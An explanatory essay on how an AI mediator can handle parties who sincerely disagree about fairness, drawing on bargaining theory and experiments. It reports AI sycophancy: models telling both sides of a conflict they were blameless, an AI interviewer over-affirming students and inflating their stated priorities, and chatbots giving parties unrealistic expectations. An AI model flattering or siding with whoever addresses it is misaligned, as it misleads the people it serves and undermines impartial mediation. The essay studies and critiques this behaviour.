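# How an AI mediator should handle parties who sincerely disagree about what is fair

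## Mediation, fairness standards and the example used throughout

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. Diplomats have long used it, and businesses now use it as a cheaper and quicker alternative to the courts. Much of a mediator's work is clearing up misunderstandings and finding trades that neither side had noticed. Even after this, two people who are honest and understand each other perfectly can still want different settlements, because one thinks fairness means putting a resource to its most productive use and the other thinks it means equal results. AI systems have begun to take on parts of the mediator's job, and such disputes are hard for them because no fact they could look up will settle the disagreement.

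### What a mediator does

An arbitrator can make a decision that binds the parties, according to the *Guide to Arbitration* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that administers both arbitration and mediation. WIPO's companion guide, *Mediation*, explains that in arbitration the parties try to convince the tribunal, and the outcome follows the applicable law. A mediator can't impose a decision, so the parties have to convince each other, and they may settle by whatever standards they like, including their business interests and the relationship they hope to have afterwards. When the parties disagree about what is fair, an arbitrator can therefore apply the law, but a mediator has only the standards the parties bring.

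A facilitative mediator helps each side understand the other's position and interests. An evaluative mediator also assesses the dispute, and the parties may accept or reject that assessment. WIPO leaves the choice between these styles to the parties. Similarly, under the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's notes on mediation (UNCITRAL, 2021), a mediator may recommend terms of settlement if the parties ask for them. An AI program that works out a division and announces it has done evaluative work, even if the parties did not ask for it.

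WIPO also warns that mediation does not suit every dispute. It needs cooperation from both sides, so it is poorly suited to cases of deliberate counterfeiting. It may also be the wrong procedure for parties who mainly want a neutral opinion on a question where they genuinely differ, and a sincere disagreement about fairness can easily become such a dispute. A mediator cannot rule on which party has the right idea of fairness, but may be able to help if they want a settlement that both can accept while they go on disagreeing.

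### Language models in the role

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, one fragment at a time. Further training turns it into a system such as ChatGPT, which can answer questions, summarize an argument or draft a contract clause.

*AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports that most AI mediation tools assist a trained human mediator. It describes a case in which a landlord wanted $550,000 over a terminated lease and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and got $275,000. Without revealing it, Sankary asked both sides to commit to the chatbot's number if their talks failed. They agreed, went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000.

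The near match, though striking, is little evidence of whether $275,000 was fair. Whatever led ChatGPT to it, the figure is exactly half of the landlord's claim, the midpoint between the claim and nothing. The midpoint between the two offers is $335,000, which is $60,000 higher, and either figure would pass for an even-handed compromise.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had a language model conduct the whole mediation and compared it with novice human mediators in a staged dispute between an online buyer and seller. They told the model to stay neutral and guide the two towards a voluntary agreement, both norms that human mediators commonly work under.

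### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary for comparing settlements goes back to the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) treated bargaining as a situation in which two people have more than one way to cooperate for mutual benefit, and asked what each should expect to gain.

*Utility* is a number expressing how much a party values an outcome. In Nash's treatment, the numbers reflect choices between gambles as well as between certain outcomes. If someone is indifferent between a sure outcome and a fair coin toss between two others, the utility of the sure outcome is halfway between those of the other two. The scale is arbitrary, as with temperature. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten, or adding five to each, does not change the preferences they describe. A utility of 8 for each of two people therefore does not show that they are equally content.

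The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Nash set it at zero for both parties, so any positive number is a gain from agreeing. WIPO makes the same comparison in its practical advice, which is that a settlement should be possible where some option serves each party better than its alternatives to settling, such as going to court.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of settlements from which no party can gain unless another loses. The parties have a common interest in improving a settlement that falls short of the frontier, but they have no common interest in moving from one settlement on the frontier to another. To choose among the settlements on the frontier, a party needs a *fairness standard*, the principle by which it judges whether a division or settlement is fair.

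### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben share a machine for 84 days. Ana earns $2,000 for each day she uses it and can use it for at most 54 days. Ben earns $1,000 a day and can use it for at most 72. If they don't reach an agreement, the machine stands idle and neither earns anything. Both know these figures, and neither may pay the other. Each person's utility is the number of dollars they earn.

The ban on payments matters because a payment would end the dispute. Nash showed that when two bargainers can pay each other, and an extra dollar is always worth about the same to them, the solution gives both the same money profit. Ana would take 54 days and Ben 30, and Ana would pay Ben $39,000, leaving each with $69,000. That settlement is both the most productive one available and an equal one. A mediator in a real case should find out early whether a payment is possible.

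Counting dollars as utility is also a simplification, though Nash accepted it as an approximation in many cases. It puts Ana and Ben on one scale, which both of their standards require because nobody can add or equalize two people's results without a common unit.

On the frontier, Ana and Ben together use all 84 days. Ana's share ranges from 12 days, when Ben uses his full 72, to 54 days. Each day moved from Ben to Ana costs him $1,000 and brings her $2,000.

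Ana sincerely thinks that the time should go where it produces most. She earns $2,000 a day and Ben earns $1,000, so by her standard she should get all the days she can use, which is 54, and Ben should get the other 30. She would then earn $108,000 and he would earn $30,000. Ben sincerely thinks that they should earn the same. If Ana gets *x* days, she earns 2,000*x* dollars and Ben earns 1,000(84 − *x*). The two are equal when 2*x* = 84 − *x*, so Ana would get 28 days, Ben would get 56, and each would earn $56,000.

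| Outcome | Ana's days | Ben's days | Ana earns | Ben earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's standard | 54 | 30 | $108,000 | $30,000 | $138,000 |
| Ben's standard | 28 | 56 | $56,000 | $56,000 | $112,000 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Ana and Ben each have a real complaint about the other's proposal. Equal earnings would cost Ana $52,000 and lower their joint income by $26,000. The productive division would leave Ben with little more than a quarter of what Ana makes. But each would do far better under the other's standard than if the machine sat idle.

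Ben may well notice that Ana's standard gives her the best result she could get. That is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove bad faith, since the same standard would give the days to Ben if their daily earnings were reversed. Ben is asking for less than his own best result, which is 72 days and $72,000.

### Normative disagreement

Ana and Ben have a *normative disagreement*, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines as disagreement over which principle should be used to choose among settlements that would benefit everyone. The paper is about AI systems that different companies train separately to bargain on their behalf. Two such systems might fail to reach a deal even if each follows a defensible principle, as happened in the paper's experiments with learning agents. The idea carries over easily to two people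 and a mediator.

They express each principle as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome from both parties' payoffs. Ana's standard corresponds to the sum of the payoffs. Ben's leads to the same division as maximizing the smaller payoff, since that payoff can be at most $56,000.

Their example is a small game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach has the higher total, 5 to 4, but Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. The concerts tie at 4 if the payoffs are multiplied, but letting a fair coin decide gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. Maximizing the sum therefore favors Bach, maximizing the minimum favors Stravinsky, and maximizing the product favors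 the coin flip. A reasonable person could defend any of these standards.

Suppose that Bach gives payoffs of (3,2) and Stravinsky gives (2,3). This game is symmetric: if the players can reach a pair of payoffs, they can also reach that pair swapped. A coin toss gives each of them 2.5 on average. The sum is 5 at either concert, so a player who cares only about the sum loses nothing by tossing. Tossing raises the minimum from 2 to 2.5 and the product from 6 to 6.25. Stastny and colleagues state this generally. They call a standard impartial if it gives the same result when the players swap places, and in a symmetric game every impartial standard selects the fair coin. This requires a coin that both players can see. Without one, an impartial standard ranks the two concerts equally, so the players can't use it to choose between them.

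Ana and Ben's disagreement disappears in the same way once their circumstances match. If both earn $2,000 a day and can use up to 54 days, every division that keeps the machine busy brings in $168,000. Ana's standard therefore allows 42 days each, and Ben's requires it.

Besides differing in productivity, parties can differ in how much a breakdown would hurt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) compares two division problems. In the first, two people in identical positions divide a bottle of wine, and three well-known bargaining formulas all give them half each. In the second, which the philosopher Richard Braithwaite posed in a 1954 lecture, a breakdown is the worst possible outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew can press his case by threatening to walk away. The same formulas all favour Matthew here, but they give different exact divisions.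 The entry finds no single formula clearly best. Ana and Ben do not have this asymmetry, since a breakdown leaves both with nothing.

Impartiality rules out some demands. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game with possible payoffs of (15,10) and (1,11). The second player would prefer (1,11), but no impartial standard would select it. Ben would be in that player's position if he held out for his full 72 days, which would earn him $72,000 and Ana $24,000. An impartial standard must rank this outcome equally with its reverse, in which Ana earns $72,000 and Ben $24,000. But Ana could earn $72,000 in 36 days, leaving Ben 48 days and $48,000. Any impartial standard that prefers more income to less will therefore rank this division above Ben's demand. The same reasoning rules out every division that gives Ana fewer than 28 days. The remaining divisions give Ana between 28 and 54 days, with Ben's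 standard at one end of the range and Ana's at the other, and impartiality alone cannot narrow that range.

### Two families of method and a common risk

One family of methods uses formulas. A *bargaining solution* picks one of the feasible settlements, given the disagreement point, so it would give Ana and Ben a definite number of days. The other family uses language models to search for wording that everyone can endorse. For example, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts and revises statements of common ground from the participants' own opinions and critiques. A shared text may leave the number of days open, but it can record what Ana and Ben already accept, such as the fact that an idle machine helps neither of them.

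Both families risk *partiality*, a systematic leaning of the mediator towards one party or one fairness standard. The choice of formula can introduce this leaning. A program that adds up the dollars and reports 54 and 30 days as the optimal division does the arithmetic correctly, but it also applies Ana's standard.

A language model may lean towards whoever is talking to it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) adapted a test from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues. They gave four widely used models 1,000 pairs of accounts, each pair telling one personal conflict from both sides, and counted how often a model told both narrators that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did so for 43% of the pairs in its consumer chat service and for 82.3% through the interface that software developers use. The models heard one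 side at a time, so these rates do not transfer directly to a joint session, where a mediator hears both. They are more worrying for the private meetings that mediators often hold with each party, because Ana and Ben could each leave convinced that the mediator agreed with them.

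## Working out what the parties disagree about

Ana asks for 54 days and Ben asks for 56, but they have only 84 to share. At first a mediator knows little more than those two numbers, and several different disputes could produce them. Ana and Ben may believe different things about the machine or about each other. They may want the days for purposes that barely conflict. They may hold different fairness standards, as they do in this example, but a mediator would have to find that out. Or one of them may have adopted a standard because it justifies a larger share.

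### Four disputes behind the same demands

Suppose Ana and Ben both think they should earn the same, but Ana says she makes $2,000 a day and Ben believes she makes $3,000. Her figure would give her 28 days, and his would give her 21. They would seem to be arguing about fairness, but their disagreement would be about her income, which a few invoices could settle. The mediator could ask them, "What could you learn that would change the number of days you want?" If Ben says he would accept 28 days for Ana once he had seen her accounts, the mediator should ask for them. In the original example, they already know each other's figures, so neither has a fact like this to learn.

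To find out about interests, the mediator can ask, "What do you need the days for, and what happens if you get fewer?" Ben might reply that he has a $50,000 loan to repay. Fifty days would cover it, leaving Ana 34 days and $68,000, and he may have argued for equality only because it was the easiest way to justify a number he needed anyway. If he says instead that he has no special use for the money but would still think it wrong for Ana to earn more than he does, he is describing a standard.

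The mediator's third question asks for that standard directly, "What would a neutral person who knew all this call fair, and why?" The reason matters more than the number. Ana's reason, that time should go where it produces most, would apply to any two people and any machine. If she can say only that she deserves 54 days, the mediator doesn't yet know her standard.

The usual way to test whether someone adopted a standard because it benefits them is to ask, "Would you accept this rule if your positions were reversed?" Ana would then earn $1,000 a day and Ben $2,000. Ana's rule would leave her with $30,000, while Ben's would give her $56,000, so by saying yes she declares herself willing to give up $26,000 for her principle. Ben's rule would give him $56,000 in either position, but after the swap Ana's rule would give him $108,000, so by saying yes he declares himself willing to give up $52,000.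 Ana and Ben both sincerely say yes, but neither loses any money by saying it, since nobody is going to reverse their positions.

### Evidence that people hold different standards

*The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) looked for the fairness standards behind people's choices when they could gain real money by acting selfishly. The researchers gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about $50, and randomly assigned each student a rate of return that would either double or quadruple whatever they invested. The students chose how much to invest in each of two games with anonymous partners. Each student then proposed how to divide the pair's total income, and a random draw decided which proposal counted.

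Suppose one student in a pair invests 200 kroner at the high rate and makes 800, and the other invests 100 at the low rate and makes 200, so they have 1,000 kroner to divide. A strict egalitarian gives each of them 500. A libertarian, in the paper's sense, lets them keep what they produced, 800 and 200. A liberal egalitarian holds them responsible for how much they chose to invest but not for the rate they happened to draw, and so divides the money in proportion to their investments, about 667 to 333.

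A single proposal does not reveal which of these a student believes in. Someone who asks for 700 of the 1,000 could be a generous libertarian or a greedy egalitarian. The researchers therefore assumed that each student weighs money against fairness. In their model, a person who thinks that *m* is their fair share of a total *X* asks for

*m* + *γX*/*β*,

where *γ* is the weight the person puts on money and *β* the weight on fairness. A person with a very large *β* asks for almost exactly *m*, and one with a *β* near zero takes everything. The ideal shows up in how proposals change from one situation to another. If the partner had invested more, for example, a liberal egalitarian would offer a larger share and a strict egalitarian would not.

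Cappelen and colleagues estimated from 190 proposals that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. The standard errors run from about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the order of the two larger groups is uncertain. But the model fit much worse without any one of the three groups. How much the students cared about fairness also varied widely. About 35% acted mostly in line with their ideal, and another 35% cared so little that their most common choice was to offer nothing.

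The researchers also checked whether students picked whichever ideal paid best at the moment. Students who did this could have justified taking an average of 59.3% of the money in situations where the ideals might differ, against 50% where every ideal called for an equal split. The students actually asked for 73% and 71%, a difference small enough to be chance. The model also fit students with high and low rates about equally well, which it should not have done if each group had drifted towards the ideal that suited its rate. This is decent evidence of sincerity, but it comes from a single business school, and most of the students asked for more than any of the three ideals would give them, so they had little need to change ideals.

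Ben is a strict egalitarian, but none of the three ideals matches Ana's, because the students were dividing a total that already existed and no division could be more productive than another. The experiment does suggest asking Ben whether it matters to him why Ana earns twice as much a day. A liberal egalitarian might accept that she earns more if she trained for years, but would object if she had merely inherited a better contract. If Ben finds this distinction important, he doesn't quite hold the standard he started with, and part of the dispute becomes a question about Ana's history.

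People can also feel entitled to something because of what happened before the dispute. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, had 45 pairs of students in Vienna play the heads of two departments in a firm. Whoever did better in a general knowledge quiz had a claim to 1,660 points of the salary budget, and the other to 830. There was then an 11 in 12 chance, settled by a dice roll, that the firm could no longer afford both claims. In that case, the pair had 15 minutes to agree on how to divide 2,050 points, or they got nothing. Winning the quiz gave no bargaining power, and in earlier experiments of this kind without prior claims, almost everyone had split the money equally.

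Just before the bargaining, the researchers privately asked both students what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, the winners said the winner should get 64.0%, and the losers said 61.6%. So most losers thought they deserved well under half, and they acted on it. The winner's share in the agreements averaged 60.5%, and only 11% of the agreements were equal splits. Of the 28 messages in which losers argued about fairness, 13 appealed to the winner's better performance. It is hard to dismiss these losers as opportunists, because they were arguing against their own interest.

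Opening offers were a poor guide to these beliefs. Winners who made an opening offer thought 66.7% was fair but asked for 71.6%. Losers who made one thought the winner should get 61.1% but offered 52.4%. A mediator who infers a party's standard from its first demand will therefore tend to overestimate how far apart the two sides are. The mediator should also ask Ana and Ben how they divided the machine in earlier years, because if Ana has always had 54 days, she may be defending a claim of this kind as well as a principle.

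### How sincere standards drift

The winners' and losers' answers in Vienna differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average, and the difference was barely significant. Still, in 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares the two students considered fair for themselves added up to more than the whole budget. When these pairs reached agreement, they took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for pairs whose shares added up to less than the budget. Gächter and Riedl asked another 22 pairs the same question before the quiz, when nobody knew who would win. The future winners and losers gave nearly the same answer, 61.8% and 62.3%.

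Other experiments have found wider gaps. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Participants who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours, while those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71 and equal total pay would be $25. The first group's figure was close to equal hourly pay, and the second group's average was about halfway between the two standards. Both standards are reasonable, and people seem to have leaned towards the one that suited their position.

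The best-known evidence comes from *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995). Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the experiment's design. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what a judge who had read the same file had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

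Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and the others only after reading it and writing down their judgments. If everyone had known their side from the start, a link between biased judgments and failed talks might only have shown that stubborn people are prone to both.

Babcock and colleagues report that, across this series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses at the award averaged almost twice the defendants', and pairs with very different expectations were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute. Participants who learned their side late showed no such bias and settled more easily. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review the same line of work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and also report self-serving bias in judgments of fairness, which they trace to selective evaluation of information. Someone who already knows they represent the motorcyclist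 gives more weight to testimony that helps the motorcyclist, and then honestly reports what the testimony seems to show.

The effect may be smaller than these results suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Knowing early which side they were on again made parties less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller. Their statistical comparison of the two experiments mostly favoured there being no effect, although they still considered the replication a success. They also found that parties' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour explained all of the effect they did see.

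Self-interest can also enter through the details of a standard that both sides share. Ben wants equality, by which he means equal earnings. Equal days would give each of them 42 days, with $84,000 for Ana and $42,000 for him. Equal earnings bring him $14,000 more. He may be sincere about equality and never have noticed that he chose the version that pays him more. His choice also depends on what he knows, because he could not have worked out an equal-earnings split without Ana's daily earnings. Roth and Murnighan studied the role of information in bargaining in a 1982 experiment, and Babcock and colleagues cite it among several whose results are consistent with self-serving bias.

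Pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania are a similar case outside the laboratory. Babcock and colleagues surveyed negotiators on both sides about which comparison groups they thought relevant. Two sides can agree that teachers should earn what comparable teachers earn and still reach very different salaries by choosing different teachers for the comparison. The researchers report that self-serving bias was associated with impasse there too, although, as Autor points out, some of the answers may have been strategic and the study was not an experiment.

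### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues later tested a remedy on 49 pairs of MBA students, using the motorcycle case. After the students had read the file, about half of the pairs were asked to think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case and write them down. One of the 23 pairs that did this failed to settle (4%), compared with 35% of the other pairs. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses at the award fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and legal costs fell by about half.

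In earlier research by the same group, telling disputants about the bias did not work. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. An AI mediator that begins by explaining self-serving bias should therefore expect each party to apply the explanation to the other. The mediator could easily ask each party for a list instead, and do so privately. Privacy matters because neither the opponent nor the judge saw the students' lists, so the students could be frank without weakening their position.

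However, the guesses that converged in this experiment were predictions of what a judge would do. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, randomly assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to represent one side of an injury case, and put the same kind of request to half of them. The request reduced the bias in predictions of the judge's decision, but the bias in the students' views of a fair settlement persisted. They also describe other researchers who tried the remedy on practicing lawyers with real cases, where it failed even for predictions. Those researchers suspected that people resist it more when they have a real investment in the outcome.

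Ana and Ben's whole dispute is of the kind that the lists did not help with, because no judge is going to rule on the machine and they have nothing to predict. A mediator might still ask for the lists because they take little effort and show whether each party understands the other's complaint. Ana could write down how little her rule leaves Ben, and Ben could write down how much the two of them lose in total under his rule. Neither is likely to change standards as a result.

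### Advice the parties bring with them

Many parties now discuss a dispute with a chatbot before they talk to each other. In *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, from the legal news service Law360, attorneys said this was making cases harder to resolve. They said clients' use of AI gave them unrealistic expectations, brought inaccurate or irrelevant case law into the discussion and made them second-guess their lawyers more often. The Family Mediation Council has also warned separating couples against relying on AI for decisions about divorce, according to Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI*.

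The lawyers' complaint fits the experimental results, though lawyers have an interest in clients trusting them, and a collection of complaints can't show how much expectations have risen. In the experiments, participants who learned their side early read a balanced file in a self-serving way. A chatbot user often writes the file too and chooses what to include, and the model's answer may simply support the user's account. Ana could arrive with a polished argument for productive use and Ben with an equally polished one for equal earnings, each believing that a neutral source had confirmed it.

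The mediator should ask early whether each party has consulted an AI system and, if so, what they told it. If Ben never mentioned that equal earnings would shrink the total, he can ask again with that fact included. Even if the new answer still favors him, he will have seen that the answer depends on what he types, and he may be a little less sure of the first one.

### What the mediator may infer from the answers

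The mediator would have learned more from a no to the reversal question than from Ana's yes, since a sincere person would say yes and so would an insincere person who had guessed the question's purpose. A no could mean that she supports the rule only when it benefits her. It could also mean that she has a reason she hasn't given yet, such as having looked after the machine for years, so the mediator should ask before concluding anything.

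Even an honest yes may not predict much. In the 22 Viennese pairs who judged fairness before they knew their positions, the students' answers were unrelated to how they later bargained. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people commit to a view of fairness once they know their positions, and may revise what they thought before. Imagining oneself in the other position is similarly detached. Ana may sincerely say she would accept $30,000 and still change her mind if she were actually in that position.

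A mediator can sometimes test an answer by giving the party something to lose. If Ana and Ben are going to share a second machine next year, and neither knows yet who will earn more with it, the mediator can ask them to choose the rule for that machine now. If Ana commits to productive use, she risks getting the smaller share, so her commitment is much better evidence than just saying yes.

The question about a neutral person's view is more useful for predicting what the parties will accept. When students in Vienna answered it knowing their positions, their answers were correlated with the eventual agreements, more strongly for winners than for losers. The mediator should ask each party separately and compare the answers with their demands. If Ana privately thought a neutral person would give her 45 days, and Ben thought one would give him 39, they would already have a settlement that uses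 all 84 days, whatever they demanded in public. In the example, Ana and Ben give the same numbers in private as in public, so the mediator can conclude that they do disagree about the standard.

That does not make either of them impartial. Each prefers whichever of the two standards under discussion pays them more, Ana by $52,000 and Ben by $26,000. This is true of Ben even though he may look more disinterested because only Ana is asking for her own best result. They may have held these views whatever their positions, or their positions may have influenced them without their noticing, and the mediator cannot tell which from what they sincerely say. The mediator should therefore take both standards seriously as reasons and should not give either one extra weight because the person who holds it is honest.

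## Interviewing the parties and guiding their conversation

A mediator who knows that Ana and Ben disagree about the standard still has to learn how much each of them would value each possible agreement. If they only had to divide the days, the mediator could measure that value in dollars. But a real agreement about the machine would also have to cover which weeks each of them gets, who handles repairs and what happens when somebody cancels, and few people could put a dollar figure on all of that.

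### Points and rankings

The most direct way to learn how much each issue matters to each party is to have them divide 100 points among the issues. Hale and Gratch did this in their staged dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping a bad review of the seller online. The sellers put an average of 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the review removed. If the buyer gets the refund and removes the review, the buyer scores 57 and the average seller 30. If there is no refund and the review stays up, they score 14 and 39. A mediator with both lists can see that the first deal is worth more in total, 87 points to 53.

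*AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010) describes an automated mediator that asks the parties only for rankings. Chalamish and Kraus argued that people find it hard to give exact numbers, especially in disputes about deaths, injuries or imprisonment. They tested both methods on 24 pairs of students who were negotiating a job contract. One student in each pair divided 100 points among the issues and gave a number to every possible outcome, while the other only ranked the issues and outcomes. Ranking took 3 minutes 32 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 6 seconds for the numbers, and the students rated it easier (8.9 out of 10, compared with 7.5). They also felt more accurate when ranking, although a ranking contains less information. The experiment doesn't show which method was more accurate, because neither set of answers was compared with later choices.

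AutoMed still needs numbers to compare whole contracts, so it makes them up. It spaces the outcomes of each issue evenly from 0 to 1, multiplies by the importance of the issue and adds up the results. Take a candidate who gives salary an importance of 5, pension and promotion 3 each, a company car 2 and working hours 1. One contract offers the middle of three salaries, the best pension, no car, fast promotion and the second best of four working schedules. It scores

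½ × 5 + 3 + 0 + 3 + ⅔ × 1 = 9.17.

Another contract offers the top salary, the middle pension, no car, fast promotion and the worst schedule, which comes to 5 + 1.5 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 9.5. The paper counts the middle pension as zero, gets 8, and concludes that the candidate prefers the first contract, but under its own formula the candidate prefers the second. A candidate who thinks the middle pension is almost worthless would still prefer the first, so the ranking alone doesn't determine the preference, and a mediator can ask the candidate which contract they prefer.

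Once AutoMed has a score for every possible agreement, it ranks the agreements for each party. It looks for one that ranks high for both, and breaks ties by choosing the agreement whose two rankings are closest. It waits until both parties have made an offer, and suggests an agreement only if it estimates that the suggestion would improve on both parties' own proposals or help one of them considerably.

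Chalamish and Kraus tested their mediator, AutoMed, on 82 students, who played Britain and Zimbabwe negotiating a tobacco treaty. All 21 pairs with AutoMed reached full agreement, compared with 15 of the 20 pairs without it, and the AutoMed pairs finished sooner. Seven of the 21 accepted a proposal AutoMed had written. Britain, which had the stronger position, was clearly more satisfied with mediation than without (7.9 out of 10 against 6.65), but Zimbabwe's satisfaction was nearly the same (6.71 against 6.63). The researchers supplied the preferences, so the trial is evidence of what a mediator can do with correct rankings, but it didn't test whether a mediator can obtain them.

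AutoMed also has a weakness that its designers admit. It searches between the parties' latest offers, which favors whoever refuses to move. If Ana insists on 54 days and Ben offers her 28, the midpoint is 41. If Ben then raises his offer to 36, the midpoint becomes 45, which is four days worse for him.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A party can also compare whole drafts, two at a time, without putting a value on each clause. Suppose there are three drafts for the machine. The winter draft gives Ben 50 winter days. The flexible draft gives him 44 days of his choice. The standby draft gives him 40 days of his choice and the first claim on any day Ana cancels. A language model is given an interview with Ben and compares each pair of drafts ten times. It picks the flexible draft over the winter draft eight times, and the winter draft over the standby draft eight times.

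A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each draft a strength so that the ratio of two strengths equals the odds of one draft beating the other. Eight wins to two are odds of 4 to 1, so if the standby draft has a strength of 1, the winter draft has 4 and the flexible draft 16. The method predicts that the flexible draft will beat the standby draft 16 times out of 17. If the language model picks it only five times out of ten, its judgments do not fit on a single scale and the mediator should go back to Ben.

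These strengths measure how reliably one draft wins, not how much better it is. A model would choose 45 days over 44 every time, although Ben might hardly notice the extra day. Utility in Nash's sense comes from choices between gambles, so the mediator could offer Ben a gamble between the other two drafts in place of the winter draft. If Ben would accept only when the flexible draft had at least a 70% chance, the winter draft is worth 70 on a scale from 0 for the standby draft to 100 for the flexible one. The mediator also has to include "no agreement" among the options, because otherwise it can't tell how much Ben gains from any of the drafts.

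### Mediator.ai

Mediator.ai, which opened to the public in April 2026, relies on comparisons of this kind. According to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI*, Ian Clarke, the founder of the peer-to-peer network Freenet, built it and announced it on the technology forum Hacker News under the username sanity. In that post, *Show HN* (sanity, 2026), Clarke recalls hiring a local mediator for a prenuptial agreement and finding the meetings useful but unsystematic. Nash's theory seemed to offer a system, but it needed a utility function from each party, which even experts struggle to write for a complicated deal. Clarke got around this by having language models compare two drafts, which he says they do well, though they are poor at estimating utilities directly.

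If Ana and Ben used it, a language model would first interview them separately about what they want. The system would then use their preferences to judge which drafts suit each of them better, and estimate their utilities from these comparisons. A genetic algorithm would search for better drafts. It would start with a batch of drafts, keep the ones that score best, combine and alter them to make a new batch, and repeat this many times. The aim is a draft with a high Nash product, which is the parties' gains over no agreement multiplied together. An earlier paper, *A Mediation Mechanism for Automated Negotiating Agents Whose Utility Changes over Time*, has a mediator use a genetic algorithm to guide negotiations between software agents.

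All of this comes from the maker's own description. The launch post reports no trial and no check of whether the model's comparisons match the ones users would make themselves. It also doesn't explain how comparisons are converted into utilities, which matters if a consistent but slight preference could be counted as a large gain. The much simpler AutoMed has at least been tested in an experiment with a control group.

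The site's fictional example is a disagreement about fairness. Maya and Daniel started a bakery as equal partners. Maya now wants 70% because Daniel has taken another job, and Daniel wants to keep the half they agreed on. The proposed settlement starts at 60/40 and lets Daniel return to an equal share if he recommits to the business. In the discussion under the launch post, a reader called mock-possum complained that the product had merely split the difference, and pointed out that Daniel's other job was paying the rent. Another, lookACamel, thought the opening split mattered less than Daniel's chance to regain an equal share. A third, aroido-bigcat, wrote that the tricky part was defining fairness, not computing it. That seems right to me for the bakery, because a better estimate of how much each partner wants the money would not settle whether the shares should depend on work or on the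 original promise.

### When the answers are wrong

Mediators often don't interview the parties before the first session. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases, and 61% in family cases. They built an automated interviewer from four modules that all run on the language model GPT-4o. One estimates the person's priorities and mood, another holds the conversation, a third checks each message before it is sent, and the last writes a report for a human mediator. Such a report can favour one party without anyone noticing, so the person interviewed should see it before the mediator does.

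In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to a human mediator, for eight to ten minutes. The AI inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

But the AI also seems to have changed the preferences it was measuring. About 37% of its messages affirmed something the student had said, nearly twice the human rate. After talking to it, students rated the issues 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. If every issue matters more to Ana after her interview, she will be willing to trade away less.

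Bergen and Kraus then told the model to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" With 22 new students, affirmation fell to about 17%, slightly below the human rate. The students' trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The second study's results omit the importance ratings, so the hoped-for gentler effect on preferences is unconfirmed. All these samples are small, and none of the students went on to negotiate.

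Preferences can also change during the dispute. Hale and Gratch had their participants state their preferences again afterwards, and the average rank correlation with the first answers was only 0.58. With four issues, that is about the correlation produced when a person swaps their first and second priorities and also their third and fourth. Some people may have learned what they cared about, others may have talked themselves into valuing what they got, and some may be unable to divide 100 points the same way twice. A mediator can respond to each case in much the same way, by reading the priorities back before proposing anything and asking whether they still hold.

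### When misstating a preference pays

A party may also give wrong answers on purpose. On Hacker News, the commenter watwut predicted that users of Mediator.ai would demand the maximum and pretend to care more than they do. Another commenter, eigenket, replied that Nash's solution ignores the size of the scale, so rating everything at a million has the same effect as rating everything at one. This is correct, but ignoring scale protects only against a party who exaggerates everything equally.

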